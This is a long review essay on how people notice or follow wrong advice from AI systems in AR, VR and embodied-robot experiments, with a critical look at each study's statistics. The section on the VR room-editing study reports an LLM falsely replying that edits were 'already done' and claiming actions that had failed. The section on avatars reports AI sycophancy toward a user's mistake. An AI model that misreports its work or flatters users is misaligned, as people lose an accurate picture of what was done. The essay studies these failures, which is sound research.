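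*Enhancing Visual Search in Large Naturalistic Environments with Augmented Reality Cueing*, a 2025 experiment with data from 35 people, tested a type of error that is easier to see than some. Wrong cues marked an empty spot in a wide landscape while the real target stood elsewhere, but people still made more errors when the cue was wrong. Adding a second cue reduced the overall error rate from 7.4% to 5.0%, but did not significantly reduce the harm from a wrong cue. This is unsurprising because both cues were always wrong in the same way. Two markers driven by one faulty recognition system may seem to confirm each other, but the second adds no evidence.

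### The overlay or the realism?

Warden and colleagues attribute their results partly to immersion, arguing that an arrow tied to the real scene is more compelling than a symbol fixed to the display, so people follow it more readily when it is wrong. But people followed the minimap just as readily, even though it was fixed to the display. Like the arrow, the minimap gave a location. In the 1998 experiment, people even noticed the nuclear device more often when the symbols were tied to the scene than when fixed to the display.

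Comparisons with handheld displays provide better evidence that the headset matters. In *Head Up versus Head Down*, Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003) set out to weigh the clutter a helmet display puts in front of the eyes against the time it takes to look down at a handheld one. Warden and colleagues describe an experiment, apparently from this work, in which soldiers received cues that were 85% reliable. The headset arrow helped more than the handheld display when it was right and did more harm when it was wrong. Warden and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of aircraft head-up displays, which project information onto the pilot's forward view. Symbols aligned with the outside world helped pilots use the displayed information but made them worse at detecting events the display did not show.

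The evidence on realism is weaker, and accounts of it differ. Yeh and Wickens (2001) report that more realistic terrain increased people's reliance on the cues when the cues were reliable. But Yeh's dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that realism had no direct influence on trust. The conference paper *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000) reports the same result. It also found no direct influence on trust from whether participants steered through the terrain, as half did, or only watched.

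These statements are compatible, because people can rely on a cue more without trusting it more. Yeh attributes the effects of realism to the targets being harder to see in the more detailed scene. A person who can barely make out a tank has to rely on the arrow, and it is sensible to rely more on a cue that is always right. This is therefore weak evidence for the realism heuristic, which would require people to believe the cue because the scene looked real. Realism here also meant detail in the terrain, which is different from presence. With only 16 participants, the study can't rule out a modest effect on trust.

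Automation bias doesn't depend on a headset. In *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, Warden (2024) ran related search experiments on a wide desktop display, in an AR headset and in VR, and found that people tended overall to follow wrong cues. They showed only a trend towards missing the uncued, high-priority target. The search fields became larger and more realistic from one experiment to the next, and only the VR scene was dynamic, so a difference between platforms would be hard to attribute to immersion.

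On this evidence, the main danger is that a cue gives people a location, so they don't have to search. Placing the cue over the scene probably adds to the danger, but only the handheld comparison tests this directly. None of these experiments shows that realism or presence makes people accept a wrong cue.

### From target cues to smart glasses

An AI assistant in AR glasses would most resemble these systems when it marks an object. Suppose a technician looks at a picture of a valve in a manual, asks the glasses which of several similar valves it is, and closes the one under the arrow. The toy-block experiments used nearly the same task, and Raikwar and colleagues also used a camera and a live vision model. If a different pipe is leaking nearby, the arrow could also draw the technician's attention away from the leak, as in the experiment with the nuclear device.

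The participants had seen their target a few seconds earlier, but people often ask an assistant about an object because they don't know what it looks like. Someone who asks which mushroom is edible has no remembered picture to compare with the one in the basket, so a wrong label should be even harder to catch. If someone deliberately chose a lookalike, for instance by altering an AR sign, it could be harder to spot than one a model picked by mistake.

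Other differences could help the user. Warden and colleagues told participants to be fast as well as accurate and gave them no feedback, whereas a technician can usually take a minute to check and may soon find out that the water is still running. An assistant can also explain why it chose a valve, which gives the user something to question, though spoken guidance may persuade people in ways that an arrow cannot.

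The error rates differ as well. In these experiments, unreliable cues were wrong between 11% and 25% of the time, and participants knew they could be. A user whose assistant has marked the right valve for weeks has much less reason to check. The 2001 results suggest that tunnelling would then be worse, but a laboratory session is too short to test how people respond to a wrong arrow after weeks of correct ones.

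## AI mistakes made while users edit a virtual room and a virtual city

The toy-block experiments gave people one cue to check at a time. Someone building a virtual place with an AI assistant has to watch for mistakes while also deciding what to build and how to ask for it. In *A Taxonomy of Confabulations and the Perception-Reality Gap*, Chen and Kristensson (2026) recorded 24 people building this way in a headset, then compared the errors in the recordings with the errors participants said they had noticed. The study measures detection only through what participants remembered after finishing each scene.

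### How the editing worked

Participants wore an Oculus Quest 2 headset and edited the virtual scene around them by speaking. Speech-recognition software turned each command into text, and a simple program classified the request by searching the text for set phrases. The system then built a prompt for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, from the request and any objects the user had selected. Depending on the request, the prompt could also include the user's position and viewing direction, a history of edits, and a structured list of the objects in the scene and their properties.

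GPT-5.2 returned a written message, which appeared on a panel in front of the user. If the request called for an edit, it also returned a list of changed objects, and the changes appeared in the scene. Users could therefore check an edit on the panel and in the scene, but the two did not always match.

The participants were between 20 and 52 years old, and half were women. About 42% had little experience with VR headsets, though half were experienced with 3D scenes from video games or design software. Each participant worked in three virtual places. In an office, they arranged furniture to match a picture. In a loft, they changed the materials of living-room objects to suit a style, such as "dark monochrome" or "warm cozy". In a city, they added buildings to a set region to make it a residential, commercial or industrial district. In each place, they did a short practice and two trials of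 up to four minutes, then answered questions about the errors they had noticed.

### What went wrong

The researchers reviewed all 1,612 turns, each made up of one command and the system's response, and found errors in 437 (27.1%). They call these errors confabulations, a term that covers edits that conflict with the user's instruction and edits that make no physical sense, such as two objects in the same spot. The errors fall into nine types.

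| Type of error | Office | Loft | City |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object in a wrong or impossible place | 76 | 0 | 223 |
| "Front", "back" or a landmark misread | 28 | 0 | 5 |
| Object facing the wrong way | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Unclear command misread without saying so | 6 | 23 | 4 |
| False claim about the scene | 7 | 4 | 19 |
| Edit made without necessary information | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong colour, material or style | 0 | 11 | 0 |
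| Too many, too few or the wrong objects edited | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claimed action that failed | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Turns with any error | 149 | 44 | 244 |
| All turns | 609 | 402 | 601 |

(Some turns contained several types, so the types add up to more than the totals.)

Placement errors were by far the most common. In the office, armchairs overlapped round tables. In the city, buildings stood on roads, overlapped each other or landed outside the region. Unless the user had selected the objects already in the region, the prompt to the model left out their positions and sizes, so it did not show which spots were taken.

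Most of the silent misreadings in the loft happened because the prompt did not explain that the ending "_st" in a material's name meant semi-transparent. The model treated the ending as the name of a style and applied semi-transparent materials without any message that it had guessed. This mistake accounted for 20 of the loft's 44 error turns and affected half of the participants.

False claims often followed a placement error. The AI would place a building outside the region, and when the participant asked it to move the building inside, it would reply that this was already done, even though the building had not moved. The AI gave a false "already done" reply in 28 turns across the three scenes. In a related error, it told one participant that a chair was gone while the chair was still in the room.

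Many of these errors came from how this system was built. A line in the prompt explaining "_st" would probably have prevented nearly half of the loft's errors. The 27.1% is therefore a poor guide to how often AI makes mistakes in VR generally, but participants still had many errors to notice.

### Errors made and errors noticed

After each scene, participants estimated how many errors they had encountered. Their estimates were significantly too low in all three.

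| | Office | Loft | City |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median errors per person | 6 | 1 | 10.5 |
| Median errors noticed | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Correlation between the two | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Average trust in the system (1 to 7) | 4.67 | 5.62 | 3.67 |

(The loft figures don't quite fit together. A median of 0 means that at least 13 of the 24 participants noticed nothing, but 14 rated how disruptive the loft's errors were, which was a question only for people who had noticed some.)

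In the loft, participants who had more errors also reported more. In the office and the city, the correlation between actual and reported errors was not statistically significant. Chen and Kristensson's explanation is that people can keep track of one or two errors, but lose track when errors come quickly and the work is demanding. In the city, participants gave an average of 25 commands in less than ten minutes and rated their workload at 4.76 out of 10, compared with 2.88 in the loft.

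The correlation could also be higher in the loft for a simpler reason, even if people were equally attentive everywhere. Participants in the loft differed mainly in whether they had no errors, one, or several, and it is easier to remember whether anything went wrong than whether it went wrong nine times or twelve.

The medians also show little sign of saturation. Participants noticed about a third of the errors in the office (2 of 6) and slightly more than a third in the city (4 of 10.5). Dividing medians is crude, but if awareness had reached a ceiling in the office, the number noticed should not have doubled in the city. The correlations are also imprecise: with 24 participants, the 95% confidence interval around the city's correlation of 0.30 runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.6, so people who had more errors may well have reported somewhat more.

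Trust also fell as the number of errors rose. It was highest in the loft and lowest in the city, though only the difference between those two was statistically significant. Participants who missed most of the individual errors could apparently still tell that the system was doing badly. That might be enough to decide whether to use the system, but it wouldn't help them find a specific error, such as a building placed on a road.

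Part of the shortfall may come from how people count. Suppose a participant asks for four houses, the AI puts them on a road, and three more commands fail to move them off it. The researchers would record four turns with errors, but the participant might remember one problem and so report too few errors despite having noticed them all.

Memory can also distort the counts. In *The Impact of Attention on Judgments of Frequency and Duration*, participants who had seen something twice estimated, on average, that they had seen it 3.2 times. *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment* reports that the frequencies people recalled were closer together than the ones they had experienced. Such compression could obscure the difference between a participant with seven errors in the city and one with 14.

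Neither explanation works well for the loft. The typical participant had only one error, which leaves nothing to merge, and we would expect memory to inflate such a small count. Some of the loft's errors probably went unnoticed, perhaps because they did not look like errors. A participant who asked for a sea-blue room and got a half-transparent vase might have thought the vase suited the room. Chen and Kristensson classify the edit as an error because the model guessed what a name meant without disclosing the guess, but the guess is not visible in the finished room.

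The recordings are better evidence of what people noticed than the estimates are. Someone who asks the system to move a building back inside the region has noticed that it is outside. Researchers could mark which of the turns with errors led to a correction, an undo or a repeated request. This would miss people who noticed an error and let it pass, but it would not rely on memory.

### Which errors people reported

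Participants also reported which kinds of error they had seen. Among those who had at least one placement or direction error, 83% reported this kind in the office (19 of 23) and 88% in the city (21 of 24). Among those who had at least one command misinterpreted by the system, 58% reported this kind in the loft (7 of 12) and 33% in the office (2 of 6). Chen and Kristensson conclude that immersion creates an asymmetry, in which people readily see spatial errors but often miss errors of meaning.

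However, these percentages are shares of people, not of errors. A participant who noticed one of ten misplaced buildings counts as having detected placement errors. Participants had about nine spatial errors each in the city, while those affected by misinterpreted commands in the loft had about two. If every error had the same independent chance of being noticed, a 20% chance per spatial error would produce the city's 88%, and a chance of about 37% per misinterpreted command would produce the loft's 58%. Real chances vary between people and between errors, so these numbers aren't estimates of anyone's performance, but they show that the difference in how many errors participants had to notice could explain the whole gap.

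Spatial errors may still be easier to notice than misinterpreted commands. Overlapping buildings look wrong to anyone, but to spot a misinterpreted command, users have to compare the result with what they meant. When they ask for a style such as "warm cozy", they may not have anything definite in mind.

Some participants reported kinds of error that they had not encountered. In the office, 3 of the 18 people without a misinterpreted command reported one anyway (17%), compared with 2 of the 6 people who had one (33%). The rates would have been the same if one fewer affected person had reported it, so the 33% is very weak evidence that anyone detected these errors. The same comparison is impossible for placement errors in the city because all 24 participants had them, so the study can't separate sensitivity from criterion for its most common error.

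The largest group of mistaken reports concerned missing objects. In the city, 11 of the 24 participants (46%) reported that the system had failed to create something they asked for, although it had omitted nothing. Six of the 11 had received false "already done" replies. The researchers' notes also describe participants who could not find a building because it was outside the region or among existing buildings. Many of these participants had probably noticed a real error but misidentified it, which can lead to the wrong fix. Someone who thinks a building is missing, for example, may ask for another and end up with two.

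Three of the nine error types had no matching question because Chen and Kristensson wrote the questionnaire before they knew which errors would occur. One was wrong colours and styles. The other two were false claims about the scene and claims to have completed actions that had failed, which the researchers consider arguably the most damaging to trust. They also conclude that confident messages masked incorrect edits. The recordings show that the messages were wrong, but not that participants believed them. The person who was told that the chair had been deleted, for example, could check by looking. The lack of a question about false reports of completed work is the study's most unfortunate gap, because these reports are the closest it comes to deception.

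### The missing comparison with a screen

Everyone in the study wore a headset, so it can't show whether people would have noticed more errors on a monitor or in a written list of changes. Chen, Grubert and Kristensson (2024), in *Analyzing Multimodal Interaction Strategies for LLM-Assisted Manipulation of 3D Scenes*, had already argued that AI errors are more disruptive in VR than on ordinary screens, because the mental load is higher and the errors conflict with what users see around them. But that study also had no screen comparison, because all 12 participants edited a living room in a headset.

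The earlier study did have one useful measure, a count of the colours and materials that were still wrong when participants stopped, satisfied that the room matched a target. An average of 4.6 errors remained after the first task and 1.8 after the second, though some of these were the participants' own mistakes. Some participants also checked the system before relying on it. One watched it recolour a single object correctly before letting it change a whole group.

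Construction researchers have compared headsets with screens, using design errors that people planted in virtual buildings. In *Impact of Virtual Reality-Based Design Review System on User's Performance*, Umair, Sharafat and colleagues (2022) asked 96 civil engineering postgraduates to find 22 errors in a four-storey building, such as a staircase that clashed with a beam. On average, those using paper drawings found 10.28 errors, those using a 3D model on a monitor found 12.13, and those using a Quest 2 headset found 12.28. The differences narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The headset group found only slightly more errors than the monitor group, even though it included all 22 participants who had used VR before.

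Other comparisons disagree about the direction of the effect:

- *Measuring the Impact of Immersive Virtual Reality on Construction Design Review Applications* (2021) tested 24 novices and 24 industry experts, and found that people detected significantly more design errors with a headset than with a desktop monitor. According to ENR's *CII Study Finds Virtual Reality Helps Reduce Design Errors*, the novices' ability to spot errors doubled.
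- Wolfartsberger (2019), in *Analyzing the potential of Virtual Reality for engineering design review*, found that people saw slightly more faults in VR than with design software on a screen.
- Horvat, Martinec and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing design review outcomes in immersive and non-immersive collaborative virtual environments*, found the opposite with ten teams of three, who identified fewer problems in headsets than on desktop screens.

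*Evaluating immersive and non-immersive VR for spatial understanding in undergraduate construction education* (Nikolic and Windess, 2019) suggests that a headset might help people notice errors of scale, such as doors of the wrong height. In the study, 32 students walked through virtual houses with 12 planted mistakes each and called out whatever seemed wrong. The headset group did slightly better overall, with the largest differences in errors of scale. In two of the four houses, headset users found 88% of these errors, while monitor users found 38% in one house and 13% in the other. These percentages are unstable because only four students saw each house in each format, but it makes sense that people judge a door's height better when they seem to be standing in front of it.

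People in these studies knew that the buildings contained errors, and their only task was to find them. They were not also giving commands or reading messages that the work was done. Higher scores could also reflect a greater readiness to report errors, since Nikolic and Windess, for example, did not count false alarms. Even so, the results make it hard to attribute Chen and Kristensson's gap to the headset. The demands of editing and the way their study counted are more likely causes.

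Having control over the view may help people find errors. In *Don't worry, be active* (Rigutti et al., 2018), one person steered through a virtual ship corridor in a headset while others watched the same view on a screen. In the laboratory, those who steered were better at detecting the planted design errors. At a public exhibition, they had an advantage only with errors that took some knowledge to recognise, such as a door handle on the same side as the hinges. The study can't separate the effect of steering from that of the headset, but it tested detection well. Afterwards, participants saw screenshots and indicated which showed an error they had noticed. One or two of the screenshots contained no planted error, as a check on false alarms.

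Unchallenged errors are common in text as well. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used an AI model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that went wrong, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The figure fell to 50% for conversations in which the user wrote more than once. Some of the silent users may have noticed the failure and simply left, so these percentages can't be set against the counts from the headset study. (Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests. Far fewer answers failed, and most of the failures still counted as invisible, but no user ever saw those answers.)

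Experienced users seem much more likely to object when an AI makes a mistake. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least fluent AI users, compared with 22.1% among highly fluent ones, who tend to push back and refine their requests. Chen and Kristensson studied non-experts who had at most 90 seconds of practice in each scene. People who edit virtual rooms every day may catch considerably more mistakes.

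### Whether software should do the checking

Chen and Kristensson conclude that user vigilance is "structurally unreliable as a detection mechanism", but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that people busy with an editing task can't accurately count the errors afterwards and probably miss some altogether. Participants' counts were still inaccurate after the first scene, even though they then knew that questions about errors were coming. Nobody had a separate period for inspection, so the study doesn't show that people would miss the same errors if they could stop building and walk around the district looking for faults.

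Automatic checks would be useful even if vigilant users could catch some errors. A program that has the coordinates of buildings and roads can check each placement for overlaps before it appears. Placement errors occurred in 299 of the 437 turns with errors, so a reliable test for overlaps and boundaries could have stopped most of them. A misread style is harder to catch because the scene data doesn't contain what the user meant, so the system would need to ask the user.

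Chen and Kristensson make four recommendations but haven't tested any of them. One is to check the recorded scene against the model's earlier claims before each new command. Another is to flag internal names such as "_st" so that the model doesn't treat them as ordinary words.

The third recommendation is to interpret directions from the user's current viewpoint. On 30 turns, the system interpreted words such as "front" and "back" using the scene's fixed axes, which could move objects in the opposite direction to the one the user wanted. Giving the model the user's viewing direction did not reliably prevent this, so Chen and Kristensson call for an additional mechanism. Ordinary code could convert directions from the user's viewpoint to the scene's axes.

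The last suggestion is to highlight the objects that a command will affect before changing a whole group. In the office, a command to rotate all the chairs also turned chairs that the participant had not meant to include. A preview would let the user catch this in advance. The user would still have to be vigilant, but would check one set of objects at one moment instead of watching the entire room.

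Chen and Kristensson also suggest that designers could reduce the harm from errors by changing how they frame a task, since people trusted the system more and found its errors less disruptive in the open-ended loft task. But only 11% of turns in the loft contained an error, compared with 41% in the city, and that alone could explain the difference. If an open-ended task did make people more tolerant of errors, it could also make them less likely to report the ones that mattered.

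## Advice from robots and AI assistants that have a body

The AI in Chen and Kristensson's virtual rooms communicated through a text panel. Other AI advisers have a face and a voice, on a screen, in a headset or as a robot in the room. Some experiments with these advisers measure whether people follow the advice, including when it is wrong. Many others measure only how much people say they like or trust the adviser, which often doesn't match whether they follow its advice.

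### A robot that advised at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would change life-or-death decisions on the advice of an unreliable AI. In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates flew 12 simulated drone missions. On each mission, they saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a checkmark for enemies and four with a tilde for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them images of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

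The adviser was a humanoid robot, 1.75 metres tall, with an expressive face. It was physically present for 66 participants, while the other 69 saw it projected at the same height. It told participants that it could process the images but might make mistakes, and that the final decisions were theirs. It did not actually process the images, and followed a fixed schedule instead, agreeing with half of the participants' first answers and disagreeing with the other half, regardless of whether the answer was correct. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile, without ever learning whether they had been right.

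Participants reversed 58.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed and kept 98.8% when it agreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. In 61.9% of disagreements, their decision about the missile also went against their first identification.

The study measured how often people followed the robot's advice, but its averages also give a rough idea of how well they told good advice from bad. If first answers were as accurate on the missions with a disagreement as on the others, people gave in about 53% of the time when the robot was wrong and 72% of the time when it was right, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. They had some idea which of their answers were unreliable. Those who stood firm had rated their initial confidence at 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who gave in.

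Participants had some reason to give in to the robot, since they had seen each picture for less than a second and could not check the robot's record. The robot disagreed with them half the time, which Holbrook and colleagues suggest might have made people suspicious, but someone who felt that they were guessing would expect about that much disagreement even from a perfect robot. Most participants made the mistake of assuming that the robot was competent, and rated its intelligence at about 4 out of 5.

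The physical robot was no more influential than the projection. The experiment compared a body in the room with the same body projected on a wall, so it didn't test the effect of having a body at all. Each participant faced about six disagreements, so the experiment could have missed a true difference of seven percentage points even if every decision had been independent. Decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other, so the real margin of error is wider.

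### Conversation without a face

The second experiment moved the same task online, with 423 participants in the United States, and varied how humanlike the robot was. One group got the animated humanoid from the first experiment. Another got a motionless machine with cameras that spoke the same lines in the same voice. The third got the same machine, but after explaining the task aloud, it gave its verdicts in a text box and did not react to participants' choices.

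| Robot | Participants | Identifications reversed after disagreement | Rated intelligence (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid that talks and gestures | 146 | 67.9% | 4.00 |
| Machine that talks | 139 | 68.9% | 4.17 |
| Machine with a text box | 138 | 65.1% | 3.97 |

Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people trusted the most humanlike robot modestly more than the least humanlike one. But the talking machine influenced people at least as much as the humanoid did, so any advantage probably came from the conversation rather than the face.

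Even this small advantage is uncertain. The humanoid and the text box differ by 2.8 percentage points, and with 800 to 900 disagreements per robot, chance could easily produce that gap. The published test was significant (p = 0.011), but it compared how much people's behaviour changed between agreement and disagreement, so the rare reversals after the robot had *agreed* also affected the result.

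I would not want to hang much on the difference between the rows, when all three are so high.

 A machine that put its verdicts in a text box still overturned nearly two thirds of the identifications it disputed. Across the three groups, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3% when the robot disagreed, which is worse than guessing. (The earlier estimate of d′ can't be repeated here. The same arithmetic would mean that people gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, and Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite. First answers were probably more accurate than average on the missions where the robot disagreed.)

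The robot's form did affect participants' confidence. Those who stuck to their answer lost about 11 points when the humanoid disagreed and 7 when the text-box machine did. Those who gave in gained about 3 points with the humanoid and 7 with the machine. Resisting the humanoid seems to have been slightly more uncomfortable, and giving in to the machine more reassuring, which fits Sundar's machine heuristic.

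The task may have favoured the plain machine over one with a face. Holbrook and colleagues point out that people expect machines to classify images well, and that a face might matter more when the task is negotiating or judging someone's intentions.

### When being in the room made a difference

Earlier research, mostly on how people felt, gave reasons to expect a physical robot to have a stronger effect. *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) lists studies in which physical robots produced more engagement, enjoyment, trust and empathy than text, voice or virtual agents. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) describes a comparison by Kontogiorgos and colleagues in which users rated a social robot as more intelligent than a smart speaker.

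Holbrook and colleagues describe an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues in which a robot asked participants to do odd things, such as throw books into the trash. Participants were more likely to comply when the robot was in the room than when it appeared on a screen.

Differences between the two tasks could explain the different results. Participants asked to throw away a book knew that books don't usually belong in the trash, but refusing a robot a favour may be harder when it is physically present. In the drone task, the robot supplied information that participants thought they lacked. If they believed that it had read the picture correctly, it made little difference whether it was in the room. A robot's physical presence may therefore do more to make people comply with something they can see is wrong than to make a false claim believable. This is only a conjecture from two experiments,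 and Holbrook and colleagues note that the greater persuasiveness of physical robots has not replicated consistently.

### Handing over a decision in a headset

In *Technological Immersion and Delegation to Virtual Agents*, Sun and Botev (2023) varied the device but kept the agent's body the same. They measured delegation, an extreme form of following advice because the person gives up the chance to check each choice.

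In their first experiment, 30 people at the University of Luxembourg played a game in which two drinks companies compete for three cities. Each company divides ten litres of concentrate between the cities, and the one that sends more to a city wins it. Participants practised for three rounds against a virtual human, then chose whether to let it play the next three rounds for them. They believed their pay depended on those rounds. Everyone did this on a laptop, in a HoloLens 2 and in a Quest 2 VR headset, and the researchers rigged the practice rounds so that the overall score was the same each time.

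Four participants delegated on the laptop, seven with the HoloLens and seven with the VR headset. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.276), and ratings of the agent's trustworthiness were almost identical.

The second experiment had 30 participants. Half used a laptop and half used a Quest 2 headset. They imagined managing a large fund and looked at 15 share-price charts. For each chart, they could predict a rise, predict a fall or leave the prediction to a friendly virtual robot. The laptop group delegated 4.1 times on average and the headset group 4.2 times (p = 0.722).

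Neither experiment was large enough to reliably detect a small effect. In the first, the data fit a 20-percentage-point increase in delegation about as well as no increase. In the second, the 95% confidence interval for the headset's effect runs from roughly 1.7 fewer delegated predictions to 2 more. For a study with 15 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the effect must be at least about one standard deviation, which here means between two and three extra delegated predictions out of 15. Having the same chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation would take about 400 people per group.

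The experiments also gave participants no errors to catch. The virtual robot had no forecasting program behind it, and participants never saw what it had supposedly predicted. A person might have delegated because they trusted the agent too much or because they knew nothing about shares.

### Bodies that lowered people's opinion of the AI

A body can also count against an AI. In *To Embody or Not*, Wang, Quek and colleagues (2025) gave 20 students in Singapore two survival puzzles. In each, the students imagined they had survived a plane crash and ranked 15 items by usefulness, first alone and then in discussion with an AI. The same small language model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, replied by text in one discussion and spoke through a realistic on-screen avatar of a middle-aged man in the other. The students typed their messages in both.

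Students rated the text version as more competent than the man on the screen, at 4.26 out of 7 compared with 3.54. Seventeen students said the text version was useful for the task, while eight said the same of the man. Six complained that the man agreed with them too easily, and two said this about the text version. Researchers use the term sycophancy for language models' tendency to agree with users too much, even when the users are wrong.

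Both versions did this. When one participant listed salt tablets alongside water as a necessity in the desert, the AI immediately agreed and praised the participant, although Wang and colleagues say the tablets are not essential. The participant made the original mistake, and the AI endorsed it. Users have little reason to check advice that repeats their own opinion.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a body makes flattery seem less sincere. They draw on an experiment with 224 people, *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025). Sycophancy lowered trust in a model with a friendly manner but raised trust in a less friendly one, whose agreement seemed genuine. If a face has the same effect as a friendly manner, a body could make sycophancy easier to notice, contrary to the worry that people check embodied AI less.

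The evidence for that is thin, however. In a sample of 20, the difference between six complaints and two is not statistically significant, regardless of how many students complained about both versions. Students always did the desert puzzle with the man on the screen and a snowy forest puzzle with the text chat. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people who live in Singapore may know more about heat than about snow, and so may have been better at spotting bad advice about the desert. The man also spoke his answers, so the study can't separate the effect of his face from that of his voice. The results cover what students thought of the AI, not how good their final rankings were.

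In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people rated the more sycophantic advisers, both human and AI, as less manipulative.

Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni that measured both opinion and behaviour. In the first, participants answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they found the AI, the less often they changed their answer. The second used a voice agent and moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you. People again liked the humanlike agent better but listened more to the robotic one.

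The third experiment was a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate with or betray the other. People became less cooperative over time with a humanlike agent, while their cooperation with a robotic one stayed steady. In the last experiment, a simulation of a self-driving car, participants did not consistently obey either kind of agent.

Scott-Sharoni suggests that people are more inclined to follow a robotic agent's answer because they see machines as more objective than humans. This agrees with the machine heuristic but is hard to reconcile with the drone experiment, where the humanoid was at least as influential as the text box. The trivia result is also a correlation with people's own ratings, so it may partly reflect what kind of people give high ratings. Following advice less is an improvement only when the advice is wrong, since someone who ignores a humanlike agent's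 correct answer loses a point without catching an error.

### Two avatars that contradicted each other

Most of these experiments had a single adviser, but *Behavioral and Perceptual Responses to 3D Character and Volumetric Avatars* (de Souza Cardoso, Schleising and colleagues, 2026) gave each participant two, so following one could mean ignoring the other. The 21 participants wore a Quest 3 headset that showed them the real room, with two boxes of cables on a table. The device on the table flashed, vibrated and beeped like a bomb in a film, and participants had three minutes to switch it off.

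Both avatars depicted the same actor. One was a modelled 3D character, and the other was a volumetric recording, which captures a person's shape and colour with a depth camera. At three steps, the avatars gave different instructions, for example about which cable to remove. Participants did not rate either avatar as significantly more trustworthy than the other, and did not consistently follow either. Many tried to follow both sets of instructions. At the first step, 16 of the 19 people with usable recordings opened both boxes.

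Speaking order seems to have mattered more than appearance. Participants followed the first instruction they heard in 65% of the 57 contradictions. The rate was 74% at the first step and 79% at the second. The overall rate is lower partly because five people never completed the third step.

The study had a good chance of detecting a difference between the avatars only if it was fairly large, about 0.64 standard deviations or more. Both sets of instructions also worked, so nobody could follow wrong advice. Still, the contradictions gave participants a reason to question the advice, since two incompatible instructions can't both be the only right way to proceed. A person who hears one confident instruction may have no such reason. Under time pressure, most participants followed whichever instruction came first or followed both. They might have compared the instructions more carefully without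 the beeping.

### The same AI as text, voice and avatar

The most direct test would give people the same wrong answers from the same AI as text, as speech and from a talking figure. The closest study is the comparison described earlier of a chatbot, a voice assistant and an encyclopedia. Conversational presentation made people judge the information as more credible, but none of the versions had a visible body.

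*Future You* (2025) let people talk to an AI version of their future self through text, voice or an avatar. Hope rose in all three groups, with no significant differences between them in hope, emotional state or motivation. These outcomes concern how people felt about their own lives, so they are weak evidence about whether voice or an avatar makes people more likely to believe a false statement.

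*Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* (2026) compared a text chat with an avatar in VR, both using a language model to explain what apps do with users' data. The avatar interested people in the subject, and some reported trusting it more, but others found it uncomfortable or disliked having to listen at its pace. Many preferred text for complicated policies because they could reread it. This preference supports the argument that spoken explanations are harder to check, but the study included no planted errors for participants to find.

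Blind and low-vision people often can't check an AI's description by looking. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) reviews studies of tools that describe images or places aloud. When blind and low-vision participants believed a recognition tool was right, they were almost as certain of its wrong outputs as of its right ones. To check an answer, users have to ask a sighted person, try another device or use another sense. Speech alone did not cause this difficulty, since a sighted listener could look at the scene. A sighted person who asks a virtual guide about a demolished building has a similar difficulty, because they can't look at the building.

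Some systems use sound alone to make an AI agent seem to have a body. In *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents*, Cheng, Bloch and colleagues (2026) used spatial audio, which makes a voice seem to come from a particular place, and added the sounds of an agent's movements. People felt more strongly that the agent was there with them, but rated it as less attentive.

AI can be highly persuasive without a body, face or voice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. AI systems changed minds more effectively than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the human experts chose the issues and prepared in advance. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. Because everyone communicated in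 text, the human persuaders could not use their faces or voices, so the results don't show who would be more persuasive in person.

Spoken AI can persuade too. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 24 people debated with an AI aloud and 32 did so in text on set topics. Both groups changed their views more than people in control conversations did. But the researchers didn't compare the two groups with each other, and the people who spoke could also read a transcript, so the experiment doesn't show whether hearing a voice makes an AI more persuasive than text alone.

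Some other features of the messenger seem to matter little when the arguments are good. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an AI argued against the unfounded beliefs of 955 people. The AI was about equally persuasive whether the researchers presented it as an AI or as a human expert, and whether or not its tone was humanlike. It moved people towards the truth, so a persuasive AI isn't necessarily deceptive.

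*An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) presents software that could support a better test. It adds an avatar to a commercial voice AI without changing the voice, the interface or how the AI generates replies. Researchers could randomly switch the avatar on or off and add a group that gets only a transcript. They would have to script the answers, because people may talk differently to a face and so get different replies from a live model. Some answers would be wrong, and participants would accept or reject each one.

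Such an experiment would have to be large. If people accept 65% of wrong answers in text, detecting a rise to 70% with an avatar would take about 1,400 decisions on wrong answers in each group. If each person judged six wrong answers, each group would need about 230 people, and more than that because one person's decisions tend to be similar. Most of the studies of bodies and voices here had fewer than 50 participants in total.

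### Liking, trusting and following

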